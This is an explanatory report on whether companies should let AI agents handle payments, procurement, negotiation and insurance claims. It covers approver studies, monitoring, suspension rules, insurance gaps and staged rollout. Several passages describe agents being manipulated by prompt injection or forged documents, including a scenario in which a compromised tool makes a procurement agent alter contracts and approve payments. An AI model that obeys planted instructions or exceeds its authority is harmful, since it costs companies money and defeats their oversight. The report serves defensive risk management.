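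Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that an approver should judge a whole purchase rather than each step. The comparison is imperfect, since people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

Letting people write their own permission rules doesn't necessarily help them block unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Those who first set standing rules blocked about 40%, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved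 two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Participants felt in control under every design.

Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with standing rules, which weakens the comparison between groups. Even without that comparison, a company should prohibit agents from taking actions such as changing a payee, because a rule that only requires them to ask for approval leaves the decision to whoever is on duty.

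Confidence is a poor guide to whether an approver has checked properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent's code sometimes passed the visible checks but contained a hidden error. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

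Skilled programmers caught more errors than beginners (57% versus 17%), while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, but the result suggests that an approver who knows repair costs is a better choice than one who knows the AI tool.

Human supervision can also help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, both alone and while supervising a recorded agent. With the agent, they avoided the manipulation more often in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. But they reported noticing fewer manipulative designs, and some looked only at the product the agent had picked. An approver who sees only the recommended supplier likewise cannot notice a better one, so the file should include the rejected bids.

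People are also less likely to fix wrong AI suggestions when doing so takes extra effort, according to a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If approving a payment takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a company should expect too many approvals.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs the original documents, a way to contact the counterparty independently, and few enough cases to have time for both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers may try to tire approvers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. The approver of an invoice should therefore open the invoice and the order, and take the supplier's phone number from the company's records.

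Sending more cases to human reviewers can make a company less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of reviewers who tire, not a study of real reviewers. Suppose a company has 200 payments to check in a day. Ten are bad, and six of those are among the 20 riskiest payments. An approver who reviews only those 20 and catches 80% of the bad ones stops about five. If the approver has to review all 200 and the catch rate falls to 20%, the approver stops only two.

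An approver's caseload should depend on how long each case takes to review. At 12 minutes a case, someone who spends four hours a day on approvals can handle 20. If the agent sends 60 a day, the company needs more approvers or tighter limits on what the agent attempts. Asking the same person to work three times as fast creates what the Frontier Model Forum calls an "illusion of oversight".

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests several ways to keep approvers effective. A company can plant known errors in the work they review, as an insurer can do with its claims reviewers. It can also track whether approvers disagree with the agent less over time, and rotate them between tasks. Anyone who benefits from an approval, such as a buyer whose bonus depends on closing deals, should not be the one who gives it.

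Planted errors need to be frequent. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden error. The samples are small, but the results suggest that alertness can fade quickly.

### What to monitor and when to suspend the agent

Limits and approvals apply to one decision at a time, so a fraud made up of many individually acceptable decisions can pass them all. Detecting it requires monitoring for patterns across decisions.

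| Signal | Innocent explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed prices drift away from an outside benchmark | The market has moved | Compare the same goods from other suppliers |
| The agent approves far more of one counterparty's requests than others' | An unusually careful repairer | Audit a random sample of that repairer's approved claims |
| Unrelated people use the same unusual wording | A shared template or chatbot | Check whether they also share an account, device or address |
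| The agent repeatedly runs into a hard limit | A limit set too low | Hold the case and read the whole conversation |

The price benchmark should come from outside the company's own deals. If every supplier gradually learns how to get higher prices from the agent, the latest prices will still look normal beside last month's. Tracking each supplier separately also helps, since one whose prices rise at every renewal while its rivals' stay flat may have found a weakness in the agent.

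A garage can have a high approval rate by luck. Suppose the agent approves 70% of repair claims overall but 38 of 40 from one garage. An ordinary garage would have about a one in 10,000 chance of a rate at least that high. An insurer that deals with 500 garages would rarely see this happen by luck, but one that deals with 20,000 should expect about two such garages. A high rate therefore justifies investigating a garage but doesn't justify stopping its payments.

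Similar wording matters most among approved cases, because an odd phrase that appears in ten successful claims may be what persuaded the agent. A script that keeps failing is only a nuisance. Since many honest people now write with chatbots, software should look for unusual phrases and ignore the polite sentences that chatbots tend to produce.

The company should decide in advance when to suspend the agent, because managers under pressure will be reluctant to stop a system that clears most of the work. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. For an agent that handles payments, holding the money is safer than asking for more approvals, because the testers caught so few dangerous commands.

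A suspension should be as narrow as the evidence allows. One suspicious claimant justifies freezing that claim, while a false bank account that got past the checks justifies stopping all changes of payee. If the same trick has worked for several unrelated counterparties, the company should suspend every copy of the agent, since the copies share the weakness. Staff on duty need the authority to order a suspension without asking a manager. They also need a plan for the backlog, because an attacker might trigger a suspension to delay honest customers or overload the people who take over.

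Before restarting the agent, the company should find the cause, fix it and retest the agent. It should also review approvals back to the earliest sign of the problem, starting with payments it can still stop.

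## Deciding whether to delegate

Caps, audits and approvals reduce what a company can lose when someone fools its agent, but they cost money and don't remove the risk. The company still has to decide whether an agent should have the job, and specialists disagree about that.

### The competing views

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs", but does not say that people must keep such roles. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-wrote, is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out large payments and most contested claims.

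Some security researchers are also sceptical. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who thinks testing catches obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* questions whether using agents for banking is justifiable at all. It rejects comparisons with ordinary scams because training helps people resist those, whereas a model's weakness lies in its architecture. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 fell for more than three in ten targeted attacks, but that figure is out of date. Opus 5 failed 2% of the time within 15 attempts on a newer set. The point about architecture still holds, but a company deciding whether staff or agents should handle its claims mainly needs to know which would lose more.

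OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, but says this won't always be feasible or worth the cost. Nolan reports that OpenAI has also said publicly that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that some attacks will keep working, but they disagree about whether a model that sometimes fails could still be a better choice than an employee who also does.

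Others think limits on what the agent can do matter more than how easily it can be manipulated. OpenAI itself recommends applying the controls that a human in the same job would be under. David C cites a stricter rule, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A claimant can't approve a payment, so under this rule an agent that has read the claimant's letter couldn't either. It could only pass facts to a person or to ordinary software.

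Anyone who wants people to keep these roles should reconsider if, for several years running, skilled attackers deceived staff more often than they deceived agents on the same cases. Anyone who expects agents to become harder to deceive than staff should reconsider if agents were still deceived more often as models improved, or if a single attack worked on thousands of copies of an agent. The case for limits would weaken if small losses below the caps added up to more than the agent saved, or if most of the harm came from wrongly denied claims, which no cap on payments can prevent.

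### How often people fall for the same tricks

In a business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and gets an employee to send money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center puts losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025. CyberScoop reports that it was the second most costly category, and that most of the money left by wire transfer. A single deception cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million in 2024, when criminals impersonated its executives on video calls with an employee in Hong Kong (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

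Losses to insurance and procurement fraud are harder to count. Aviva's figure of £233 million for 2025 covers only the claims it suspected were fraudulent, and a company that buys from a dishonest bidder may never learn that it overpaid.

None of these totals can be compared with an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many fraudulent emails produced the $3 billion, and some victims never report their losses. The employees' actions were also subject to other controls, such as a second signature, while many tests of agents count any harmful action as a successful attack even if a later check would have stopped the payment.

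Companies do count attempts when they send harmless fake scams to their own staff and record who clicks. But clicking is only the first step in most frauds, and a company can change the click rate by making the email more or less convincing. Employees also typically get one generic message, whereas attackers in the Arena watched each response and made hundreds of attempts. Other experiments are closer to the four roles, and people did badly in them. Untrained participants missed 35% of fake photographs, though trained claims handlers might do much better. Only 13.6% of the testers supervising a coding agent rejected a dangerous command.

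A company can run its own comparison by having the same attackers submit the same test claims to both its staff and the agent, under the same rules and limits. If the attackers' true success rates were 2% against one and 4% against the other, the company would need about 1,100 attempts against each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 2% and 20%, roughly 50 attempts against each would be enough. Few companies can afford the larger trial, so many will have to decide without knowing whether their agent is slightly better or slightly worse than their staff.

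### What an illustrative claims desk gains and loses

A company might receive 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them from people trying to manipulate the agent that decides them. If 2% of those attempts succeed and each takes the most the agent is allowed to pay, the company loses that amount 40 times a year. If a successful method spreads and 60% succeed, the company loses it 1,200 times.

Now suppose that manipulators would also succeed against staff 2% of the time. After paying for the agent, its tests and its audits, the company saves $1 million a year in staff time. The agent wrongly denies 100 more honest claims than staff would, each doing $4,000 of harm, or $400,000 in total. Let a be the share of manipulators who succeed against the agent, h the share who would succeed against staff, M the number of manipulators and C the cap on each payment. The yearly benefit of delegating is

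B = $1,000,000 − $400,000 − (a − h)MC

Delegating therefore stops paying when a exceeds h + $600,000/(MC).

| | Cap of $1,500 | Cap of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to manipulators if 2% succeed | $60,000 | $2 million |
| Losses to manipulators if 60% succeed | $1.8 million | $60 million |
| Benefit of delegating if 2% succeed | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Benefit of delegating if 60% succeed all year | −$1.14 million | −$57.4 million |
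| Success rate at which the benefit disappears | 22% | 2.6% |
| Time in which a 60% method uses up the year's benefit | 18 weeks | 4 days |

The larger cap would normally save more staff time, because the agent could decide more claims. But for the company to tolerate a 22% manipulation success rate with that cap, the benefit before manipulation would have to be about $20 million, not $600,000.

Even the small cap leaves less room than it seems to, because the best model in the simulated refund shop failed 28% of the time, although that figure is based on a broader definition of failure.

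Earlier detection is worth far more with the large cap. About 38 manipulators arrive each week, so a method that works 60% of the time causes about 22 more losses a week than staff would have. These extra losses cost about $33,000 a week with the small cap and $1.1 million with the large one. If news of the method attracted five times as many manipulators, the company would have about three and a half weeks to notice with the small cap, and less than a day with the large one.

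Whether to delegate also depends on the chance that a manipulation method spreads. If nobody would notice the method all year, delegating with the $50,000 cap pays only when that chance is below about 1% a year. With the $1,500 cap, it still pays with a chance as high as 34%. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of a new attack precisely enough to rely on a 1% threshold, which is a strong reason to choose the smaller cap.

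Even without manipulation, wrongful denials can change whether delegating is worthwhile. If the agent wrongly denied 250 more honest claims (about one in 400) than staff would, the benefit would be zero under either cap. Sending every denial to a person would prevent many of these errors but reduce the savings.

### One weakness in every copy

The average loss can also hide how bad the worst year is. Suppose 40 clerks run the desk, and each has a 5% chance in any year of falling for some trick that works on them 60% of the time. On average, two clerks do. Those two see 100 of the manipulators, and 60 succeed. Another 38 succeed against the other clerks, for a total of 98 losses. In about 95% of years, the total is between 40 and 156.

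If 40 copies of one agent replace the clerks, and the agent has the same 5% chance of such a weakness, the average is still 98 losses a year. But on average, 19 years out of 20 have 40 losses and the other has 1,200. With the $50,000 cap, that year costs $60 million. The chance of going five years without such a year is 77%, so a good five-year record is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Real clerks share training and scripts, so their weaknesses overlap too, but probably less than those of identical copies.

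### Whether insurance would pay

A company can try to insure against a year of heavy losses, but it first has to separate its own losses from claims that others make against it. Crime insurance is the usual cover for money sent to a fraudster, but it often doesn't pay out even when the person deceived is an employee. National Law Review explains that cover for employee theft generally doesn't apply, because the employee is a victim and not a thief, and that insurers often dispute whether the loss was "direct".

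Replacing the employee with an agent makes insurance cover less certain. Wells (2026), in *AI‑driven fraud and corporate crime*, notes that crime policies commonly define an employee as a "natural person", which could put theft cover in question when AI fills the role. Crime insurers suggest that using AI won't defeat an otherwise valid claim, but Wells advises checking the wording. Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026) warns that breaking a policy condition may jeopardise cover. If the policy requires a phone call before any change of bank details, a company whose agent skips the call could lose both the payment and the insurance cover for it.

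Cyber insurance has a different gap. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most policies are written for security events such as unauthorised access, but an agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat the loss as a non-cyber event. Losses therefore look easier to claim for when a planted instruction hijacks the agent than when a forged receipt deceives it.

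Many insurers are also trying to exclude AI risks from general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard American exclusions for generative AI. They concern injury, property damage and advertising, so they matter less in these roles, where losses are usually financial.

Dedicated AI policies exist, but their limits are modest compared with the $60 million year. Armilla AI (2026) advertises liability cover of up to $25 million per organisation, including for autonomous agents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists another product with a limit of $50 million and compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the public positions insurers had taken, just over half claimed cover, a fifth excluded it, and the rest were unclear. These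 figures come mostly from public material rather than signed policies, so actual cover is probably smaller. A liability policy that helps with a lawsuit from a wrongly denied claimant may not repay money the agent sent to a fraudster.

Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers one model failing at many insured firms, and Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for such failures. These losses are hard to price because, according to Li in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, records of what agents did are sparse and agents' behaviour varies from run to run. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the AI insurer AIUC, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from policies that weren't designed for agents. AIUC has a commercial interest in this estimate because it sells policies that are, but the policy wording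 that Wells discusses shows the same uncertainty.

A contract with the agent's supplier may not cover this kind of loss, because suppliers often disclaim liability for it. A buyer can ask for compensation if the supplier changes the model without notice or its software fails to enforce an agreed limit. Both are under the supplier's control, so it has less reason to refuse.

### Conditions for approval

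A company could approve an agent for one of the four roles if it can show all of the following:

1. It can afford the worst case. If the agent can make 40 payments a day of up to $1,500, and staff check the accounts every five working days, the figure is $300,000.
2. Adaptive attackers have tried to manipulate the agent on the real task. Failing in 13 independent scenarios would give reasonable evidence that their success rate is below the small cap's 22% threshold. The large cap's 2.6% threshold would require 114. Either result holds only for attackers about as skilled as those in the test.
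3. Staff can reverse a bad decision before it does serious harm, for example by cancelling an order or reopening a claim.
4. Anyone the decision affects can reach a person with the power to change it.
5. A named manager is responsible for the losses, and staff on duty can stop the agent at once.
6. The insurer and the agent's supplier have confirmed in writing which losses they will bear.

A lack of insurance need not block approval if the company can bear the loss itself, but failure to meet any other condition should. In its interim advice of August 2026, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also calls for named responsibility and the ability to halt an agent immediately, and tells organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. DIGIT reports a simpler NCSC test: an agent isn't ready if the organisation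 can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

### Suitable and unsuitable cases

| Role | Suitable | Unsuitable | Why the unsuitable case fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Renewing small software subscriptions below a price ceiling, with a right to cancel | Agreeing a ten-year lease on the company's only warehouse | One bad clause could bind the company for years |
| Procurement | Reordering from vetted suppliers and paying accounts already on file | Adding suppliers, changing their bank details and approving payments to them | The agent could pay a false supplier without anyone else acting |
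| Claims | Paying delayed-baggage claims of up to $300 after the airline confirms the delay | Ending payment for a patient's hospital care | The patient may go without care before an appeal succeeds |
| Fraud review | Clearing small alerts that a verified record explains | Releasing large foreign transfers because the customer's explanation is convincing | The bank may be unable to recover the money |

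Cases that suit delegation still need adaptive tests, a named owner and a way to escalate to a person. For instance, when an agent negotiates the subscriptions, ordinary software should also reject any contract that lacks the right to cancel, because the supplier may try to remove that right during the talks.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent that resembles the unsuitable one. A company gives it broad access to email, contracts and finance, and checks its permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses that tool to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action. The company could make the role suitable by having the agent propose suppliers, an employee confirm their bank details, and software release payments that match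 the orders.

Deciding whether to pay the baggage claims may not require an agent. If the airline supplies its records in a standard form, ordinary software can compare the dates and pay, leaving the agent to read the claimant's letters. The six agencies also advise considering simpler alternatives, including dropping a low-value process.

### Starting small, widening and withdrawing

The six agencies recommend giving an agent more access and independence in stages, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw them. The claims desk could begin like this:

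| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Recommend decisions, which staff don't see until they have made their own | No more errors than staff on 2,000 ordinary claims, and a passed adaptive test |
| Small authority | Approve claims of up to $200, on a tenth of the workload | No false approvals in a random audit of 300, and staff who notice planted frauds within a week |
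| Wider authority | Approve claims of up to $1,500, with denials left to people | The current cap stays until a new test justifies raising it |

The shadow stage measures ordinary accuracy but hardly tests resistance to manipulation, because nobody gains by fooling an agent that can't pay. A year with little fraud under a $200 cap is poor evidence about a $1,500 cap, which offers a fraudster seven and a half times as much. Before each increase in the cap, the company should therefore run a new adaptive test and raise the test attackers' rewards to match.

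The claims desk can also use its figures to decide when to withdraw the agent's authority to pay. The $600,000 annual benefit is about $11,500 a week, which eight false payments of $1,500 would wipe out. If audits over a month suggest that the agent makes eight more of these payments a week than staff would, it is costing more than it saves and should lose that authority. A trick that works on unrelated claims still calls for immediate suspension, whatever the monthly figures.

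When the company gives the agent a new model, tool or set of instructions, it should return the agent to the shadow stage until the agent passes the tests again. Suppliers sometimes retire a model at short notice, so the company should test a replacement in advance.

It is hard to withdraw an agent's authority if nobody is left to do the work. The company should keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims during a suspension, and subtract their wages from the agent's savings. Those staff could decide a random 5% of claims throughout the year, audited in the same way as the agent's. That would keep their skills current and give the company a human error rate for the same kinds of claims.
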